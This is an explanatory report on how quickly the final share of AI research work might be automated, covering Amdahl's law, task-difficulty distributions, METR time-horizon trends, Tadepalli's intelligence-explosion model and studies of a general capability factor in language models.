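# Whether the last AI research tasks to be automated fall slowly or all at once

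## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of developing better AI systems. AI companies already use their own models for a good deal of this work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes what could happen if AI systems did all of it. They would build better AI systems, which would in turn do better research, and progress might keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of computer chips. This outcome is usually called an intelligence explosion.

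Forethought's analysis starts from the point at which AI can do every research task. Before then, AI does most of the research and people do the rest, and the human part limits the overall pace. That limit rises steeply as the human part shrinks. A laboratory where AI does 90% of the work can go at most ten times as fast as it did without AI, and at 99% the limit is a hundred times. This report is about how long that last stretch takes. Outsiders have time to watch and respond if the step from 90% to 99% takes ten years, but mostly don't if it takes ten weeks.

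### What the work consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. They run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas.

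Suppose a researcher suspects that a new way of filtering training text would improve a model. She has to judge whether the idea is worth any computing time, write the filter, train small models with and without it, notice when a run goes wrong, and work out whether the difference in scores is real. Someone then has to decide whether to use the filter in the next large model. Every stage involves decisions like these. The main distinction in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is between engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, picking what to try next).

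Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, published a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Modelled on the American government's database of occupations and their tasks, the list divides the work of a frontier laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI split a task further wherever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times.

### Amdahl's law for research

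Suppose a piece of research takes people T hours without AI. AI takes over a fraction f of those hours and does that part s times as fast, while people do the rest at the old pace. The human part now takes (1 − f)T hours and the AI part takes fT/s. If one part has to wait for the other, the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is the Amdahl ceiling. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents instead of processors. The work that needs serial human thought limits the speedup, however many agents a team adds.

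The table gives the ceiling, and then the speedup for two finite values of s.

| Share of the work AI does (f) | Human hours left per 1,000 | Ceiling | Speedup at s = 30 | Speedup at s = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 23 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 | 29 | 474 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 30 | 900 |

When AI's share of the work rises from 99% to 99.9%, it takes over only nine more hours in every thousand, but the ceiling rises tenfold. Halving the share of work left to humans doubles the ceiling, whether that share falls from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%. How fast the ceiling rises therefore depends on how long each halving takes. If the human share halves every year indefinitely, the ceiling doubles every year, which is fast but involves no jump. If the human share instead drops from a few percent to zero within months,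 the ceiling disappears.

The right-hand columns show that an explosion needs a large s as well as an unautomated share close to zero, so the ceiling alone can mislead. Their values of s come from a thought experiment in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, for which interviewers asked five AI researchers in March 2024 to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The speedup would be 30 for work in which every step waits for the one before, and 900 for work that splits perfectly among the copies. At s = 30, automating 99% of the work gives a speedup of 23 and automating all of it gives 30, so the last percent hardly matters.

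Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes this point formally. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Amdahl's law treats f and s as independent, but with a fixed stock of chips they are not, because each newly automated task leaves fewer chips for the rest. In Tadepalli's model neither kind of progress can replace the other, and when he fitted it to recent data, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulation runs. This result is uncertain because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, but it suggests that the last few tasks may not be the tightest constraint. In the model, the automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it, yet an explosion can still happen if the share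 left to humans shrinks fast enough relative to the rate at which new ideas get harder to find.

The simple formula assumes that more output on one task cannot make up for less on another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, an economic model of AI in science generally, instead treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a third quantity, alongside the share of tasks and the productivity on them. The formula also counts labour but not waiting time. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model, and faster researchers do not shorten a training run that lasts months. Finally, the formula assumes a fixed project, but a laboratory may prefer to use its gains to attempt more routine work in the same time, a response that computer scientists know as Gustafson's law.

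METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Amdahl's law would predict a large individual gain and a much smaller collective one. This is a weak test, because METR regarded the staff polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and because the pace of benchmark scores depends on chips and the difficulty of new ideas as well as on labour.

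### What "90% automated" means

The f in the formula is easy to confuse with other measures of automation, such as the share of task types automated. If AI does 54 of the 60 tasks on a list, that share is 90%. But if the other six tasks used to take 40% of everyone's hours, f is 60% and the ceiling is 2.5.

Asking researchers how they spend their time now is misleading in a different way, because people move to whatever work is left. A researcher who used to spend a tenth of her week choosing experiments and the rest writing code hands the coding to AI and spends the whole week choosing experiments. If AI later learns to do half of what she does now, she will report that it has automated half her job, but the automated share of her original week has gone from 90% to 95%. Anthropic describes a similar shift, with people spending most of their time on the "single-digit fraction of work" that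 involves setting direction.

Counts of output can also mislead. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that is only a share of the lines in one activity. AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such extra work raises AI's share of total output but doesn't reduce the work that humans still have to do, so the ceiling stays the same.

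In this report, *automated share* means the fraction of AI research work that AI does instead of a person, weighted by the hours people would need to do the work without AI. *Residual tasks* are the research tasks that people still do when AI does most of the others. Checking AI's work counts as human work, even where nobody had to do it before. This matters because Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift people towards verifying experiments.

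Epoch AI has a related scale that rates how the work on a single task is divided between AI and a person. Anthropic has adopted this scale, with the levels labelled AL0 to AL5.

| Level | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | All of the work |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Works much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, reviews everything |
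| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves |
| AL5 | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

A task at a high level can still take human hours, so the share of research at that level is not the automated share. Suppose every research task reached AL4 and supervision took a tenth of the hours that the task used to take. AI would then lead all of AI research, but the Amdahl ceiling would be ten. For August 2026, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic puts 26% of its research at AL4, which is not the same as an automated share of 26%. The definition of AL5 is also slightly ambiguous, because Mint describes it as work with no human in the loop, whereas Epoch AI allows "little or no human involvement". The difference matters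 here because the ceiling would be 100 if humans still worked 1% of the old hours, and there would be no ceiling if they worked none.

### Why a task stays with people

A *task threshold* is the level of AI capability at which a task becomes automatable. The most common measure of progress towards these thresholds is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes. According to Tadepalli, the longest time horizons double every four to seven months. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. That is near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. These tasks are tidier than real research. For example, Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects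 at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

A task can also stay with humans because AI does it unreliably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally found a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, and of 27 minutes at 80%, for the model, which was released in late 2025. How much this unreliability matters depends on how long the results take to check. A model that succeeds half the time can try again if an automatic test shows at once whether its code works, but it saves hardly any human hours if a person needs nearly as long to check a result as to produce it.

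Or people may choose to keep doing the task themselves. A *sign-off step* is a human review or approval that remains because of policy, trust or law, even where AI could do it. Chan and colleagues note that governments may have to decide whether to require minimum levels of human involvement in AI research, and propose that companies keep lists of the actions their AI systems may take with and without human approval.

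In practice the reasons overlap. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of it remains because AI reviewers miss things and how much because the company wants a person to look. The difference matters for any forecast because more capable models can take over the tasks AI cannot yet do and, perhaps more slowly, the ones it does unreliably, but they do not by themselves remove a human step that people have decided to keep.

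### A long remainder or a short one

Those who expect the last tasks to be automated slowly think that research tasks differ greatly in what they demand, and that the hardest to automate will be automated one at a time. Anthropic does not think a stall is likely, but it allows that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would need a new idea. Very few such tasks would be enough to limit progress. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, part of an online debate about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, one contributor supposed that AI gives little help with ten research activities that together make up 1% of the workload. Progress then cannot go more than 100 times as fast, however superhuman AI is at the rest. The contributor concedes that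 this is too simple, because excellent choices of experiment could partly compensate for slow execution.

Those who expect the last tasks to be automated quickly think that most research tasks depend on the same general ability, so a model good enough for the hardest tasks will arrive soon after one good enough for typical tasks. On this view, research taste might be "just another AI capability", as Anthropic's essay puts it, which AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. People who hold this view can also fully accept the bottleneck argument. On one reading from the same debate, every milestone in *AI 2027* already refers to the weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman coder", for example, has to beat all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, including the worst bottleneck. This reading makes the milestones consistent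 with Amdahl's law but doesn't show that they will come soon. The two sides still disagree about how far apart the thresholds for different tasks are and how quickly rising capability will get from one to the next.

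## How the spread of task difficulty sets the pace of the last few percent

Economists who model automation assign each task a threshold, the level of capability needed to automate it. The automated share is the fraction of the work whose thresholds capability has passed. A small gain in capability automates nearly all the remaining tasks if most of their thresholds are close together, but only a few if the thresholds are spread over a wide range.

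Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model of the whole economy on this idea. They break work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. Each task has a complexity, which they prefer to interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs to do it. An index I marks the most complex task machines can do, and it grows exponentially, as the performance of computer chips has. The human share at any moment is the share of work with complexity above I.

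Task complexity may have an upper bound. Korinek and Suh justify a bound by arguing that the human brain has finite computing capacity, which limits how complex the tasks people do can be. Automation then has a finishing date. In their main version, the human share falls in a straight line and reaches zero after T years. They set T to 20 and to 5, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. These dates are assumptions, and the model provides no evidence for them. With T at five years, going from 90% to 99% automated takes five and a half months, and the last percent takes under three weeks.

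A bound doesn't guarantee a short ending, though. The straight line comes from an exponent that Korinek and Suh set to 1. If it were 2, so that thresholds thinned out towards the top, the same five-year case would take 13 months to go from 90% to 99% and six more to reach 100%.

Complexity may instead have no upper bound, which Korinek and Suh represent with a Pareto distribution, a curve economists often use for incomes. The human share is then I^(−k), where k is the *tail index*. Each doubling of I removes the same fraction of what is left, so the human share takes as long to fall from 1% to 0.1% as from 10% to 1%, and it never reaches zero. The decline could be even slower. If the human share fell in inverse proportion to elapsed time, for example, each halving would eventually take about twice as long as the one before.

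The table shows how much difference the shape makes. All three curves start with no automation and reach 90% in year 10.

| Spread of thresholds | 10% left | 1% left | 0.1% left | Nothing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (straight line) | Year 10 | Year 11.0 | Year 11.1 | Year 11.1 |
| Pareto | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Never |
| Slower than Pareto | Year 10 | Year 110 | Year 1,110 | Never |

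According to the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), these scenarios differ mainly in how task complexity is distributed. Korinek and Suh also consider a mix of the bounded and Pareto cases, in which AI quickly automates a large part of the work, perhaps most cognitive jobs, but an unbounded tail remains, for instance for legal or cultural reasons. The pace of automation over the first nine-tenths of the work would then be a poor guide to its pace over the last tenth.

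### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the whole

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation to automation. When productivity rises fast in farming and manufacturing but slowly in many services, farm and factory goods become cheap and take a falling share of spending. The slow sectors then come to dominate the economy, and growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

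In Aghion and colleagues' main example, which is equivalent to the Pareto case, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows at a steady exponential rate. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because their tasks are the scarce ones. So automation can approach completion without growth accelerating. The example concerns goods, but Aghion and colleagues argue that the same bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the search for ideas. They admit that economists don't know enough to say how automation really proceeds, so the constant fraction is an assumption made for convenience.

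How much the slow tasks matter depends on the *substitution elasticity*, σ, which measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0, extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another at all, as Amdahl's law assumes. Between 0 and 1, every task is essential, but more of one can partly offset a shortage of another, so a laboratory that is bad at choosing experiments can compensate somewhat by running more of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links, because infinite output on all the others still leaves total output finite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

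Tadepalli works out what σ does to the ceiling. With L human researchers, an automated share α and unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, research output cannot exceed

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this is L/(1 − α), the Amdahl ceiling times the number of researchers. For higher σ, we can split the exponent 1/(1 − σ) into 1 + σ/(1 − σ). The 1 comes from people moving onto the remaining tasks, which puts more of them on each one. The σ/(1 − σ) comes from the abundant output on automated tasks, which partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere.

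In the January 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti calculate this second effect on its own for the American economy. They assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy and that machines become infinitely productive at it. Output then rises by 14% if σ is 0.25, by 50% if it is 0.5 and by 238% if it is 0.75.

For a research laboratory, where people can also move, the ceilings as multiples of L are:

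| Substitution elasticity σ | Ceiling at 90% automated | Ceiling at 99% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 464 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 370 | 134,000 |

The bottom row uses Tadepalli's central value. If it is right, the last 10% of the work hardly constrains a laboratory, because the ceiling of 370 is far above anything it could reach soon. But nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI, and such models borrow their values from studies of how machines and workers substitute for each other across the economy. The nearest evidence on AI is Whitfill and Wu's work on how easily computing power replaces research labour. They got 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and a value indistinguishable from zero when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. The remaining work could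 therefore hardly matter, or it could limit progress as much as Amdahl's law implies.

The ceilings also assume unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli shows that with L human researchers and a finite amount of AI labour X, measured in equivalent human researchers, further automation stops helping once the automated share of tasks passes X/(L + X). Korinek and Suh derive the same threshold for the economy. A laboratory whose chips supply nine times as much labour as its staff gains nothing from automating beyond 90%. Past that point, its AI labour is spread so thinly that people do better to go back to some of the automated tasks. To keep benefiting from automation up to 99%, it needs AI labour equal to 99 times that of its staff. The threshold holds for any σ above zero.

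### From time horizons to a shrinking human share

Forecasters had to judge how far apart task thresholds were before anyone could measure progress across them. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, defined the gap as the extra effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that AI needs to do all cognitive tasks compared with 20% of them. Dividing this gap by the growth rate of effective compute gives the length of the transition. The logic still holds, but researchers can now use the measured trend in METR's time horizons instead of the gap.

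Tadepalli turns that trend into an automated share with four assumptions. He measures a task's difficulty by its length. A model with a time horizon of h hours can do every task up to that length and none beyond it. He weights tasks by the hours they take, as in the definition of automated share used here. And he assumes that, above some length h₀, the hours of work thin out along a Pareto curve. The human share is then

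1 − α = F₀ (h/h₀)^(−k)

where F₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀. Each doubling of the horizon automates a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the work that people still do.

To estimate k, he took the 96 machine-learning, software, security and reasoning tasks in METR's suite with actual completion times from skilled people, and fitted the curve to the tasks longer than four hours. This gave k = 1.31. Using tasks longer than one hour instead gave 0.52, the bottom of his range. The top, 1.87, comes from a METR study of 246 jobs that experienced open-source programmers did on their own projects.

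The horizon has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/k) to cut the human share from 10% to 1%. At k = 1.31, this factor is 5.8, or about two and a half doublings. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the cut would take about 330 days.

| Tail index k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Growth in horizon needed | Days from 10% to 1% | Days, software progress only |
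|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 84 times | 840 | 1,820 |
| 1.31 | 60% | 5.8 times | 330 | 720 |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.4 times | 230 | 510 |

The last column applies if laboratories stop adding computing power for training. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more training compute for the rest, so progress from algorithms alone takes roughly twice as long. The results also depend on the trend's starting date. The doubling time over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, which would lengthen the 330 days to about 500. None of these figures includes the effect of automated AI research speeding up the automation of the remaining tasks.

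Suppose AI had automated 90% of the work when its horizon was a working week of 40 hours. To reach 99%, it would need to manage projects that take a person about six weeks if the tail index k is 1.31, or more than a year and a half if k is 0.52.

### Whether progress then sustains itself

The time from 10% to 1% doesn't settle whether AI research speeds up without limit. Tadepalli addresses this with a model in which research improves a technology level A, and A in turn improves research. He objects to the standard growth model because it treats researchers as interchangeable units, so that enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore divides research into tasks. Its main equations are:

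- Growth of the technology level: dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)
- Human share of tasks: 1 − α = A^(−μ)
- Research output per unit of computing power on automated tasks: cA^η

R is research output. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The constants δ and c only set the scale. The human share and the efficiency of AI labour both improve with A, at speeds given by μ and η. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

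Growth accelerates without end only if two conditions hold:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

If the first condition fails, the stock of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, however many tasks AI can do. If the second condition fails, AI labour becomes plentiful, but the set of tasks that still need humans shrinks too slowly, and progress slows to the pace those tasks allow. A higher σ makes the capability condition easier to meet.

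Nobody can observe A directly, so Tadepalli rewrites each condition as a ratio of growth rates that has to exceed one. For efficiency, he divides the yearly improvement in AI's output per unit of computing power (0.92 in logarithms, or about 2.5 times a year) by the growth of research staff at leading laboratories (0.86, or about 2.4 times). The result is 1.07, barely enough. The capability ratio is

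k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

where s is the 46% software share, g_h the growth rate of the horizon and g_R the growth rate of staff. It comes to 3.45. This means that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges spanning the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in another 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is usually the tighter limit.

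The tail index changes the time from 10% to 1% by a factor of more than three, but it explains only 2% of the variation in whether both conditions hold, because the capability ratio is well above its threshold at the central values. Lowering the tail index to the bottom of its range, or setting σ to 0, leaves the ratio at about 1.4 if everything else stays at its central value. If both are low, the ratio falls to about 0.5. So in this model, the remaining human tasks prevent a sustained acceleration only if the tail is thick and tasks cannot substitute for one another.

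The model leaves out some of the strongest arguments on each side. It omits the computing power needed for experiments, which might hold back research even if AI labour were unlimited. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task, so it doesn't separately represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

### A year or a century

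Jones and Tonetti's measurements of past automation give a far slower pace than Tadepalli's central numbers, which have AI taking over about 92% of the remaining work each year. Their slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* put the rate at around 2% of not-yet-automated tasks each year. At that rate, the human share would take 115 years to fall from 10% to 1%. The rate was higher in some industries, at 3.2% a year for software and 4.2% for computers and electronics, but even these imply 72 and 55 years.

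Part of the gap comes from the method. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to act as a historian, list 150 tasks for each industry and mark which ones firms had automated at various dates. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to improve it. They also count each task equally, no matter how many hours it takes.

But the larger difference is that Jones and Tonetti describe what firms did with tractors, robots and computers, while Tadepalli describes what AI models can do in tests, on tasks that need only a computer. A firm automates a task only when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker. AI research involves little physical work, and laboratories adopt their own models quickly, so a century looks much too long for automating it. The historical record is still a reason to expect tasks to be automated later than test results suggest.

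In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures: one in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people keep 5% of tasks forever, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Output per person was nearly the same in all three for 75 years, because at the slow historical rate, automation takes so long to reach the last few tasks that whether they can be automated hardly matters over that period. At Tadepalli's pace, output in the three futures would differ noticeably within a few years.

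In their March 2026 revision, Jones and Tonetti compare two speeds of automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, the equations produce infinite income around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

### How far to trust the tail index

The estimate of k is based on very little data about long tasks. Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's suite contains 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people had completed and timed only five of them. Real research includes projects that last months, and the index depends on how common those are.

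The central value may be too high. The fitted k rises from 0.52 to 0.73 to 1.31 as the starting point moves from one hour to two to four, whereas it would stay about the same if the hours followed a Pareto curve. A sample with a maximum task length tends to produce this pattern, because the work appears to run out just below the maximum. METR's research-engineering tasks have an eight-hour limit. The study behind the 1.87 has a similar problem, since METR asked the programmers for jobs of at most two hours.

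GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, includes much longer tasks, up to 605 hours. Tadepalli fits an index of 1.34 to it, close to his central value of 1.31, but this index counts tasks, and he warns that it isn't directly comparable with one that counts hours. If the number of tasks longer than T falls as T^(−a), the hours in those tasks fall only as T^(−(a − 1)), because longer tasks contain more hours each. So an index of 1.34 for tasks means about 0.34 for hours, and the step from 10% to 1% would take three and a half years at the 131-day doubling time. GDPval covers ordinary professional work, not AI research, so 0.34 is no better as a central estimate. But the correction removes the apparent support for 1.31 and makes a remainder lasting years more plausible than the central estimate suggests.

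In a rough check, the human share given by the fitted curve also looks too low. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the METR sample, so with k = 1.31, a horizon of 16 hours would leave people only 12% of the work. Claude Mythos Preview had reached that horizon by spring 2026, yet in August Anthropic put only 26% of its research at AL4. The two measures differ, but an automated share of 88% is hard to believe. Tadepalli uses only the curve's rate of decline, which can be right even if its level is wrong. For example, if every research task were ten times as long as its counterpart in METR's suite, the human share would reach 10% later but then fall to 1% just as quickly.

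Using length as a stand-in for difficulty is harder to defend. One justification is that AI may have a constant chance of going wrong in each hour of human-equivalent work, which would make it fail more often on longer tasks. But some short tasks are hard for other reasons. A few people may take only an afternoon to decide which of two research directions should get a laboratory's chips for the next quarter, but nobody can grade their decision until much later. METR scores its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. Its tasks average 3.2 out of 16, and none scores above 8. If the remaining tasks are mostly short and messy, a longer time horizon on tidy tasks doesn't show how soon AI will be able to do them.

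The assumption of sharp thresholds probably introduces less error. Success rates rise gradually, so AI will do some tasks unreliably for a while, but METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete has the same doubling time at 80% success as at 50%. This suggests that requiring higher reliability delays the whole process without lengthening its final stage.

The formula assumes that full automation never happens, since A^(−μ) never reaches zero. Tadepalli acknowledges that this makes his model unsuitable for studying what happens once AI does everything. If length were the only obstacle, task difficulty would have an upper limit, because no individual's task can take longer than a working life of about 80,000 hours. A horizon of 16 hours is some 12 doublings short of that, or about four and a half years if the horizon doubles every 131 days. With k = 1.31, the formula would by then leave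 people about two hours of work in every million, so its failure to reach zero would hardly matter. But the formula can't represent a single new AI model passing all the remaining thresholds at once, so its smooth decline is not evidence against a sudden finish.

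## Evidence that AI abilities rise together as one general factor

An AI model that beats another on a coding test usually beats it on tests of mathematics and general knowledge too. This pattern is the main statistical support for the view that AI will automate the hardest research tasks soon after the typical ones, because both depend on the same general ability.

### How researchers extract a general factor

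In the early 1900s the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones. He proposed a single *general factor* to explain this, and developed factor analysis to measure it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes how the same method applies to AI, with tasks replacing the test questions and language models replacing the people who answer them.

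The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. This one uses invented models and scores, in percent.

| Invented model | Coding | Mathematics | Choosing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 8 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 10 |

We calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation is 0.79 between coding and mathematics, 0.92 between coding and choosing experiments, and 0.68 between mathematics and choosing experiments.

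Then we standardise the scores. For each test, we subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Each test now has a variance of 1, and the three together have a variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most from model to model, provided the squared weights add up to 1. Here it is

G = 0.60 × coding + 0.55 × mathematics + 0.58 × choosing experiments

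The variance of G is 2.6, which is 87% of the total. One number per model therefore captures most of the differences between these models.

If every pair of K tests had the same correlation r, the first component would account for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.7, that is 73%. Unrelated tests give 1/K in a very large sample, but chance can produce a much larger share in a small one. Researchers check for this by shuffling each test's scores across the models thousands of times and comparing the real first component with the shuffled ones. Krakauer (2026) did this for eight models and four tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and the shuffled scores gave a first component above 61% about one time in twenty.

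Many studies use factor analysis instead of principal components. Factor analysis is meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each, so the percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

### One factor or several

Early studies reached conflicting results. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three correlated only moderately. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. The statistical fit was poor, though, as expected with only 29 models.

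In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. He repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests, and the general scores from the two sets correlated at 0.99. But his tests were very similar, since all but three came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between this result and the previous one as a sign that such studies don't cover a wide enough range of abilities.

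Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a more varied set of twelve tests and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance in scores, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. General factors in people typically explain 40% to 50%. Part of the difference may arise because models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores unusually consistent. The tests left out spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence.

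*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in language models' scores on eight common benchmarks, and that the first three together explained about 97%. Among models that share a training recipe but differ in size, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

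More recent work also mostly finds one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for a set of frontier models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds two dominant dimensions in a much larger table of public scores.

The lowest figure, only about half the variance for the first component, comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, whose data include tests of vision and computer use. The second component is barely distinguishable from chance, but it is easy to interpret. It is high for models that are good at working as agents (carrying out long tasks with software tools) and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

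| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor 66%, plus a weaker second factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component nearly 80%, first three 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
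| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Two main dimensions |

The percentages depend heavily on which tests are included. Krakauer got 90% from five text-only benchmarks. Epoch AI got about 50% from a broader collection, but it also had to estimate many missing scores. Nobody has a list of tests that represents AI research, so none of these figures is the share of research ability that a general factor accounts for.

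### A single scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They assumed that one number describes each model and checked how well that worked, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and models go from failing to passing within a small range of capability.

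On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. The set of tests also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven of the benchmarks it started tracking in July fed into the index.

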